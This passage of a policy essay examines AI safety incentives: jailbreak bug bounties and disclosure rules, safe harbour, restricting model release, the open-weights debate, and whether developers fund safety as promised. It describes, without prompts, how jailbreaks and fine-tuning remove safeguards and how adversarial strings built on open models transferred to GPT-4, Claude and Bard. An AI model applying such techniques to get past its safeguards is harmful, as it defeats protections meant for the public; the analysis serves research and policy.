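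According to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak is severe under the draft only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or money an attacker needs. A model that found a software flaw before it became public would greatly help an attacker, but a model that found the same flaw once ordinary scanners could detect it would add nothing. This rule stops developers from paying for reports of what people can already find with a search engine. It also lowers a jailbreak's severity rating whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

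### Reward, fix and disclosure

Under its April terms, OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 to the first person to find a true universal jailbreak. In July OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty an ongoing programme, which now covers GPT-5.6. A prize for the first finder encourages speed, but testers have little reason to continue after someone wins it. Anthropic instead pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Paying for each one costs more when safeguards are weak, but that is also when the developer most needs to know about every flaw.

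OpenAI pays much less for flaws reported through its public safety programme, up to $7,500 according to Quinn. For conventional security flaws, an exceptional critical finding can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and bonuses OpenAI added in November 2026 can raise the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A tester who can do both kinds of work therefore has a strong financial reason to look for conventional flaws. Even $50,000 is small compared with the $50 million in expected losses from the jailbreak in the earlier example.

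After paying the microbiologist, the developer has to address the flaw. It can block the wording she used, but a variation may still work. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that in 2023 OpenAI refused to pay for reports of model safety issues because they weren't separate bugs that it could fix directly. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe many abuse risks as inherent to useful features, which often shouldn't be switched off but need protection against large-scale exploitation.

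Although a developer would save money by paying only for reports of flaws it can fix, a dangerous flaw is worth knowing about even if nobody can fix it, because the developer could monitor users more closely, restrict access or delay its next release. Anthropic, for instance, also uses its bounty to check whether its monitoring detects the testers' attacks.

Finally, a company has to decide what the microbiologist may tell others. OpenAI and Anthropic both require testers in their biology programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it gives permission to disclose them. Google, which says "we buy bugs, not silence", asks for reasonable notice before publication but doesn't try to control what researchers disclose.

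Secrecy is easier to defend for a jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon, because publishing it would help attackers and it might also work on other companies' models. But secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the same flaw. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline in 2027 because AI makes this more likely. A compromise for biology is to publish the number and severity of successful jailbreaks but keep the prompts secret, so that outsiders can judge the safeguards without learning how to defeat them.

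### The programmes in late 2026

Google began a programme in October 2025 that pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI products. The top base reward is $20,000, for reporting attacks that make a flagship product take rogue actions, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Reporting attacks that steal sensitive data earns $15,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts three of four categories of prompt attack. Google probably excludes injections that only change what a model writes and pays for reports of attacks that lead to theft or a harmful action.

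Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that Microsoft had revised its rules on AI more often than any other company they studied, mostly to refine how it assesses reports and decides what to pay for them. Microsoft's definitions include inputs that reliably make a model produce a highly unexpected output.

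Mozilla's 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' models, so a tester may be able to sell a jailbreak that the developer's own programme does not cover. It rewards jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data according to their severity and impact. Through the bounty platform HackerOne, Anthropic also takes reports of jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that help with cyberattacks.

| Programme | Who can take part | What it covers | Top reward |
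|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Agent hijacks and harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | $50,000 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | $35,000 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Public | Rogue actions, data theft and other security flaws; no jailbreaks or alignment issues | $30,000 with bonuses |
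| Mozilla's 0DIN | Outside researchers | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and training-data leaks in many developers' models | Depends on severity |

### What 264 AI companies accept

Most companies that sell AI products offer much less. Piao and colleagues took 264 of them from lists by the market research firm Gartner and searched websites, bounty platforms and security contact files for their vulnerability reporting rules. They found no public reporting channel at 96 companies (36 percent). About 40 percent offered rewards. Only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities, although nearly half of the model providers did.

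The researchers then counted how often these 48 companies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw. In this table, "model extraction" means copying a model's abilities or contents by questioning it, and "hallucination" means stating something false as fact.

| Flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
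| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that put their own data or models at risk, and are less willing to accept reports of flaws that may harm others, as we would expect from the externality argument. But a data leak is also easier to define than a harmful answer, and the companies gave practical reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted evidence of a real impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for an AI model, and five said it was difficult to reproduce.

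The counts are small, and a company's practice doesn't always match its written policy. The coding company Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code on a user's machine, although its policy did not mention AI. Piao and colleagues also couldn't examine private programmes, through which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of the most serious jailbreaks. Some policies have changed since the study, in which Piao and colleagues classed OpenAI among the companies that took AI safety reports only through an unpaid channel.

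However, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 percent of the publicly reported incidents in the study, but only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates their share, since a chatbot's offensive answer is more newsworthy than a flaw that engineers quietly fix. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these reports through a dedicated channel, even if they don't pay for all of them.

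### Safe harbour and shared reports

People who test safeguards often have to break the developer's terms of use. Without a safe harbour, the microbiologist might lose her account or face a lawsuit for reporting her jailbreak. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of those that did not.

These promises have limits. Under its security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against a researcher who, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to follow its rules. The company can still close her account, and its promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. It is also unclear whether the promise would protect someone who tested for jailbreaks without joining the private programme, because jailbreaks are outside the security bounty's scope. A better clause would define good faith by what the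 researcher did, cover model behaviour explicitly and let someone other than the company settle disputes.

Even a broad safe harbour cannot authorise researchers to commit crimes. Longpre and colleagues give the example of possessing sexual images of children, which is often illegal even when the images are evidence of a flaw in an image generator. They still consider safe harbours essential for researchers who act in good faith.

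Longpre and colleagues' main concern is that a flaw in one model often exists in others. If a microbiologist finds phrasing that exposes a flaw in five companies' chatbots, she may have to complete five different forms. The researchers compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form used by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

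FLARE-AI lets people write one report of a flaw and send it to everyone affected. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Other reporters must complete only six fields but can fill in up to about thirty. They can then choose recipients among developers, flaw databases and bodies such as CERT, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it automatically.

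Longpre and colleagues refined the form by having security researchers report real flaws through early versions, but they haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally.

Private bounties also conflict with shared reporting. Anthropic lets participants in its security bounty report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, but testers in its biology programme need its consent before they disclose a jailbreak outside the programme. OpenAI's April terms put all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. If a biology jailbreak works on several companies' models, only the company that pays for it may therefore learn of it. Developers could solve this by agreeing to let testers send such findings to the other developers' safety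 teams, or to a coordinator they all trust.

### Who judges the claims

Critics can fairly object that the developer writes the rules, decides whether a report meets them and pays when it does. Anthropic judges jailbreaks in its biology programme by its "sole criteria and discretion". A company could exclude the flaws that would embarrass it most or dismiss a valid report, and a non-disclosure agreement might stop the tester from going public.

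A 2026 dispute over Fable 5 shows the difficulty of relying on a company to assess reported flaws in its own model. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that after a researcher shared examples of harmful output, Anthropic concluded that some had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material. It may well have been right, but only Anthropic could search its records, and it had an obvious interest in the answer.

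Independent triage would help with this. A developer could give an outside body the questions, the scoring rubric and access to the same version of the model. That body would rerun the microbiologist's prompt, decide whether she had earned the reward and publish how many claims it had accepted. It would need staff who understand biology and whom the developer could trust with dangerous answers. It would also need an income that didn't depend on pleasing the developer. A bounty platform meets that last condition poorly because the developer is its customer. 0DIN is more independent of the developers whose models it tests, but a business that helps organisations deal with AI flaws has some reason to overstate them.

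An outside judge of individual reports would still have to follow the developer's rules on which flaws qualify for payment. If the developer paid only for biology jailbreaks, the judge would have to reject an equally dangerous one in chemistry. Letting the judge help set those rules would solve this, although developers would be reluctant to promise payment for flaws they hadn't chosen to look for. Even then, a developer could accept the verdict, pay the $50,000 and keep selling the model without fixing the flaw.

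## The case for restricting release directly

Research funding and bounties both leave a developer free to release a model before anyone knows whether it is safe. If a developer or government holds the model back instead, the public can't misuse it during that time, even if safety researchers haven't yet found a way to protect it and no outsider has discovered its worst flaw.

### Harm that nobody can undo

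The argument for restriction is strongest where a mistake would cause permanent harm, because compensation can't undo deaths even if the company can afford to pay it. Seger and colleagues worry mainly about extreme harms, citing a definition that starts at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A release can also be permanent. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all its customers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US government order. It could do so because customers used the models through servers and never had copies. A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the download page, but anyone with a copy can keep using it and pass it on. Suppose people would use a model for two years, with the same risk every day, and the developer learns after 30 days that it is too dangerous. Withdrawing the model then would remove 96 percent of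 the risk if it were hosted, but might remove almost none if its weights had been published.

The developer could publish a corrected version, but a fix reaches only the users who install it. An ordinary software update usually benefits the person who installs it. A safety update to an AI model often removes abilities, as Seger and colleagues point out, so even well-meaning users may prefer the old version. Someone planning an attack has good reason to keep it, so even if 99 percent of users installed the update, the other 1 percent could include every attacker.

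Once a model's weights are public, attackers may not need to find a flaw, because they can remove the safeguards themselves. Users could switch off the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, by deleting a single line of code. People can also fine-tune an open model, which means training it further on examples they choose, to restore abilities that the developer had removed. This greatly reduces what a bounty can achieve. If the microbiologist from the earlier example reports a jailbreak in a hosted chatbot, the developer can try to block it for everyone, but attackers with an open model don't need her jailbreak.

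Published weights can also help people get around the safeguards on models that developers keep private. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used two open models to generate strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same method worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Running a model also costs far less than training one. The paper estimates that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train the largest version of Llama 2, while anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour.

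Testing a model before release can be worth the delay even if the model turns out to be safe enough. Suppose the company in the earlier example still expects $10 billion in profit, but the chance of the $500 billion accident is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 20. Three months of testing would show which. If the company released the model immediately, the expected damage would be $15 billion, so society would lose $5 billion on average. If it tested first and released the model only in the safer case, society would gain $2.5 billion on average. Even if the delay cost $1 billion, testing first would be $6.5 billion better than immediate release. But the delay would achieve nothing if the tests couldn't tell the two cases apart.

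Restriction also achieves less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Seger and colleagues draw on an analysis by Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without publication and whether they can use it. They also ask how many people would work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how hard they are to distribute. The answers usually favour openness in software, because attackers tend to find flaws on their own and automatic updates distribute the repairs. For highly capable AI models the answers lean towards caution, although Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative and expect it to vary from model to model. The case for restriction is therefore much stronger for a model clearly more capable than any an attacker can already download.

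### Forms of restriction, from mildest to strictest

| Form | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | How people use and misuse the earlier stages |
| Access for vetted users | The developer, sometimes with a government | Who the users are and what they plan to do |
| Withheld weights | The developer | What others could make the model do by altering it |
| Capability thresholds | The developer, under rules it wrote beforehand | Tests for dangerous abilities |
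| Government authorisation | A regulator | Tests that it runs or reviews before release |
| Pause | A developer, or several governments together | Signs that nobody can yet make the next models safe |

The order is approximate. A developer can keep its weights private and still sell access to everyone, which affects ordinary users less than selling access only to a short list of vetted customers.

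In a staged release, the developer offers a small version of the model through an API, watches how people use it, and adds protections before offering a larger one. Having to add many protections between stages is a strong sign that the developer shouldn't publish the weights, because anyone with the weights could remove those protections. Users have to wait for the benefits, and rivals that don't wait can take the developer's customers. Staged release is also bad at revealing rare dangers. If one user in a million wants to build a biological weapon, a trial with 10,000 users has only a 1 percent chance of including one.

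Vetting lets a developer offer a dangerous ability to people who can use it for defence. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, while a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer, for defensive work in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. An attacker with that ability would leave users very little time to install Microsoft's fix for such a flaw. OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, companies and government partners.

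The split between versions makes the model less useful for everyone else. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, because a wide margin makes it harder for a jailbreak to get a harmful request through. In response to the government's order, it then trained a stricter filter that blocks even more harmless requests during routine programming.

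Vetting becomes riskier when trusted users receive a copy of the model's weights. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked them publicly. Seger and colleagues suggest that developers check each applicant's plans, past work and funding, and mark every copy with a unique fingerprint. The fingerprint could help identify the source of a leak, but the developer still couldn't recover the leaked copies.

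A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs different evidence from one deciding whether to open an API, because users who have the weights can change the model. Seger and colleagues therefore want testers to fine-tune a model before release and find out how dangerous they can make it. If the threat is serious and the benefits don't outweigh it, they would withhold the weights by default, though not necessarily forever. A model that is too dangerous today might be safe to publish once hospitals, banks and governments have better defences.

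With capability thresholds, a developer specifies in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, sorted models into numbered safety levels. A model reached the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could do without a language model, or if it showed a low level of autonomous ability. Setting the thresholds early helps because the company commits to them before it has a finished product to sell. But testers can miss an ability that users bring out with clever prompts or extra software, sometimes many months after release. The company also writes the thresholds, runs many of the tests and can change the policy.

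Government authorisation takes the final decision on release away from the company. In the United States, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested a system like the one for new medicines, in which a regulator approves each product before sale. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected. Seger and colleagues argue that only regulation can enforce safety rules before a developer publishes a model, since courts can hold the developer liable only afterwards. But regulation raises compliance costs, and the industry may capture its regulator. Approval is also of little use unless the regulator has enough skilled staff to understand the tests.

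A pause stops the training of more capable models as well as their release. Bengio and colleagues had this in mind when they asked governments to be ready to halt development. A pause is the only form of restriction that addresses dangers arising inside the company. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mainly fear that AI systems will soon train more powerful successors without human help. A rule about public release wouldn't prevent that, because the training could happen before any customer saw the new model. A pause is also the hardest form to sustain, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, and governments that stop together need a way to check on one another.

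### What binds developers at the end of 2026

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to restrict release. Since August 2026 it has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market under the AI Act. The Act does not require developers to obtain a licence before release, so the Commission needs a reason to intervene in each case. If a developer had already published a model's weights, the Commission could stop the developer from offering them but could do little about existing copies.

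No US federal law requires approval before an AI model is released. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain models before sharing them with other trusted partners. Officials select these models using a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The focus on cyberattacks is another weakness, since a model with little ability to carry them out could still help someone make a pathogen.

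Section 3(c) of the order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing. But Just Security argues that the same section lays the foundation for a mandatory system, because regulators would need this kind of test to know when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

Ten days later the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes as the first known time the US has used these powers in this way. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing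 System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that companies now treat the government's requests as orders.

The government gave little public account of its evidence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter didn't specify the national security concern, and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders can't compare its account with the government's case until that case is published. Anthropic still supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair process based on technical facts.

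In August the administration reportedly finished the detailed rules for its voluntary reviews but kept them secret. The rules were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models they covered. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. The secrecy still matters, because developers can't plan for a standard they haven't seen and the public can't tell whether officials apply it equally.

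State laws are public and binding, but they mostly require developers to disclose what they do. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the main duties in New York and Illinois begin in January 2027. All three states require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). None of the three requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

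The laws can still influence a release indirectly, because a company that ignores its published safety framework risks a penalty and public embarrassment. In New York, however, the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The company in the earlier example would hardly notice a $3 million fine, which is 0.03 percent of the $10 billion it expects to earn. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing today's tests into law, but a legislature could instead authorize a regulator to delay releases and update the tests.

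Stricter rules may follow. On 18 November California published recommendations for new legislation that include safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). According to Hashim and colleagues, the proposals also include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the companies. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory testing before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but these bills had not become law by late November. Democrats won both houses in that month's elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that the shape of any federal AI law was still unclear.

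Companies can promise more than the law requires, but they can also withdraw those promises. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, then dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In June it made a milder promise to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for this work. Officials would have better evidence, but the promise doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait for their approval.

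### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights think that restriction protects the companies' power as well as the public. They argue first, as supporters of bounties do, that outsiders find faults the developer's staff miss. People who have the weights can also fix some problems without the company's permission and send it their fixes. Outside scrutiny also makes it harder for the company to hide embarrassing faults.

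Seger and colleagues reply that this benefit depends on the type of fault. A developer can usually fix a simple bug, such as a data leak, cheaply on its own, and outsiders can report many of these bugs without access to the weights. They accept that openness helps more with complex problems, because some dangerous behaviour appears only after someone alters the model. To study these problems, they suggest that developers let selected researchers fine-tune the model through a special API.

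This reply is only partly convincing, because the researchers would still depend on the company they were investigating. The company could refuse access to its critics or forbid the experiments most likely to embarrass it. Seger and colleagues recognise this danger and propose that an independent body decide who gets access and how much. Without such a body, supporters of openness have the stronger argument on this point.

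They also argue that openness helps safety researchers outside the companies, many of whom can't study the most capable models. Researchers who use a model through an API may not even know exactly what they are studying. In one case that Seger and colleagues cite, researchers wanted to measure the effect of a training method by comparing two OpenAI models, but gave up because they couldn't tell whether the models differed in other ways. They could have checked if OpenAI had published the weights and training details.

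The paper answers that different research needs different access. Researchers who measure a model's behaviour can often use an ordinary API. Those who study its internal workings need nearly full access, but the paper judged in 2023 that their methods weren't yet practical on the largest models. Many academics also lacked the computing power to run such models. Both obstacles could shrink as methods improve and chips become cheaper, which would strengthen the case for openness. Public funding for computing power would also help, but only if researchers had access to the models.

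The broadest argument for open release is that it spreads power. Emad Mostaque, who led Stability AI when it published Stable Diffusion, said, "We trust people, and we trust the community", and objected to control by an unelected body. If anyone can adapt a model, small companies can compete with large ones, communities can build tools for their own languages and needs, and users can keep more of the money they make with AI. Linux, an open-source operating system, similarly gave people a serious alternative to Microsoft's and Apple's products.

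Seger and colleagues agree that open weights give more people control over how they use AI, but they doubt that openness spreads control over the most advanced models. Training such a model cost between $10 million and $100 million in computing power in 2023, and they expected this to rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. A volunteer with a copy of the weights can't compete at that scale. Openness can also strengthen the original developer, which can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

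People can also benefit from a model without having a copy of it. For example, a trusted laboratory could use a dangerous drug-discovery system and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. For decisions about AI itself, the paper recommends citizens' assemblies, company boards with publicly chosen members, and democratic regulation. These would give a say to people who will never download a model. However, few developers have adopted them, whereas anyone can use published weights immediately.

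Restricting release concentrates power in whoever decides who gets access. Seger and colleagues warn that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party. The Center would still let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but would require public disclosure and court review. Publishing a model's weights avoids this problem because no official or company can take them back, but that also leaves no remedy if the model proves dangerous.

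## Whether developers pay what they promise and what the money buys

Developers and their foundations have made several large promises of money and computing power since 2023, and some are old enough to check.

| Promise | Date | Amount | Conditions | Delivery so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge | July 2023 | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years | No clear method of calculation | Far less than 20%, according to six people who knew the team's work |
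| AI Safety Fund | Late 2023 | Over $10 million from four developers and several philanthropies | Grants go to independent researchers | Two rounds of grants, with some money left |
| OpenAI Foundation | October 2025 and 2026 | $25 billion in all, and at least $1 billion within a year | The $25 billion is for curing diseases and "AI resilience" | $50 million in grants from its community fund |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 and February 2026 | £27 million from governments, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Up to £1 million per grant | About 60 grants |
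| Anthropic's matching of staff donations | Pledges made before 30 September 2026 | Over 550 million shares, worth about $53 billion | Staff must donate first, and they choose the charity | Mostly still to come |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | October 2026 | 5% of the company's shares, worth about $80 billion | Shareholder approval | A $200 million commitment to study AI's effects on workers |

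### OpenAI's computing pledge

When OpenAI set up Superalignment, a team meant to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, it promised the team 20% of its computing power. Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. His six sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, resigned and wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

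The pledge was also too vague to enforce. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the final year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1 percent of the computing power it had secured in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but later said it was still keeping the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the whole company. A commitment that broad is much easier to keep, because the company needs computing power for filters and tests anyway. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they disagreed only about when the shortage got worse, and Leike's public account supports them.

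OpenAI could reinterpret its pledge, and Anthropic could drop its promise to pause, because nobody outside either company could enforce them. A better pledge would state the number of chip-hours due each quarter, name the team that should receive them and let an outsider check the records.

### Grants to outside researchers

Developers have a better record with smaller sums given to outside funds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 and helped to pay for its AI Safety Fund. Other donors include Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund's total of just over $10 million includes the other donors' money, so the developers gave less than that.

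The fund has supported some useful work, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the test as a way to find out whether frontier models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses. A developer could use such a test to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, so research money can also make release restrictions work better.

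The Alignment Project belongs to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It began with over £15 million, and the institute lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the original backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total.

Published accounts differ on how much of the £27 million has been promised to researchers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes it as available through the fund, with a second round of grants still to come. The Alignment Project says on its website that it awarded over £27 million in the first round. If the website is right, the average grant was about £450,000 and the second round needs new money.

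These sums are tiny for the companies involved. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. At that rate, the company takes in $10 million, about the size of the entire AI Safety Fund, in about 80 minutes.

### Promises in the billions

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised far more. In 2026 OpenAI announced that the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion within a year on life sciences, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience. Only the AI resilience spending is likely to include much safety research, and the announcement included no separate figure for it.

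According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation's community fund has awarded $40.5 million to 208 local organisations and allocated another $9.5 million to groups that use AI in areas such as health. These grants may do a lot of good, but they don't pay for safety research.

The foundation also has little recent experience of spending on this scale. OpenAI's nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018 and only $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit company, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. One billion dollars would be about 20 times the 2018 figure.

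Anthropic's promises are larger still, but they are made in shares. Employees pledge some of their shares to charities they choose, and the company matches these pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. About half of the employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. TechCrunch estimated that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could add about $53 billion, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

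Most of this money hasn't reached a charity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic has already shown investors a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments, but an expense can be recorded well before the donation is made. Some shares will also go into funds that hold donors' money until the donors recommend a charity. If Anthropic's share price halved before the transfer, the donations would be worth half as much.

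The match could still greatly increase funding for safety research. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. If 5 percent of the $76 billion went to safety research, that would be $3.8 billion, or about 380 times the size of the AI Safety Fund. But thousands of employees will choose where the money goes, and Anthropic hasn't promised that any particular share will go to safety.

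The Public Benefit Fund is mainly a plan to share wealth. Its first stated focus is the labour market, and Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by half (The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026)). According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Anthropic has ruled out using the fund for lobbying or political donations, but when it announced the plan it had not decided how to choose recipients. Safety researchers might receive some of the money, but this isn't guaranteed.

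Anthropic's accounts also show why a share of profit can be an unreliable source of funding. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the filing a company must make before it sells shares to the American public. In thezvi's reading, the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year but reported a loss of about $80 billion. As Anthropic's value rose, it had to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares, which caused the loss. A promise of 10 percent of reported profit would therefore have paid nothing. One percent of revenue would have raised $168 million in the third quarter.

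### Safety's share of spending

Outsiders have only rough estimates of how much of the industry's effort goes into safety, and each estimate measures something different.

| What it measures | Estimate | How it was made | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 1–3% of AI papers | Bengio and colleagues cite a count of papers about safety | Leaves out work that companies don't publish |
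| Money | About 9% at ten to one, 1% at a hundred to one | Eyal-Cohen and Arbel compare spending on capabilities and safety | Depends on which projects count as safety |
| Staff | About 3% of OpenAI in late 2023 | 25 people on Superalignment out of roughly 770 employees | Leaves out the company's other safety teams |
| Computing power | 5% | Starting point of Gan's scenario | An assumption, not a measurement |

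Most of these figures are in the low single digits, but their agreement is weak evidence because each uses its own definition of safety, and the definition can change the figure a lot. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If every 100 units of work needed another 20 units of monitoring, the monitoring would use about 17 percent of the total. It might prevent a serious accident, but researchers wouldn't learn from it how to build a safer model. A company that had promised a fifth of its computing power to "safety" could therefore come close to keeping its promise without doing any safety research.

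Better records would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work, including who ran each job, on which chips and for what purpose. Companies would publish the totals, and auditors would check them. In the paper's example, a company uses 66 percent of its computing power for capability research when it isn't trying to slow down, and 20 percent when it is.

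Dean and Larsen think strong audits could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat, which would be accurate enough to detect a cut from 66 percent to 20. But if the error is 6 percent of all computing power, an auditor couldn't reliably tell a company that used 5 percent for safety from one that used none. Small pledges are therefore harder to verify than large ones, unless the company gives the computing power to an outside team that can confirm it arrived.

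### How much society should spend

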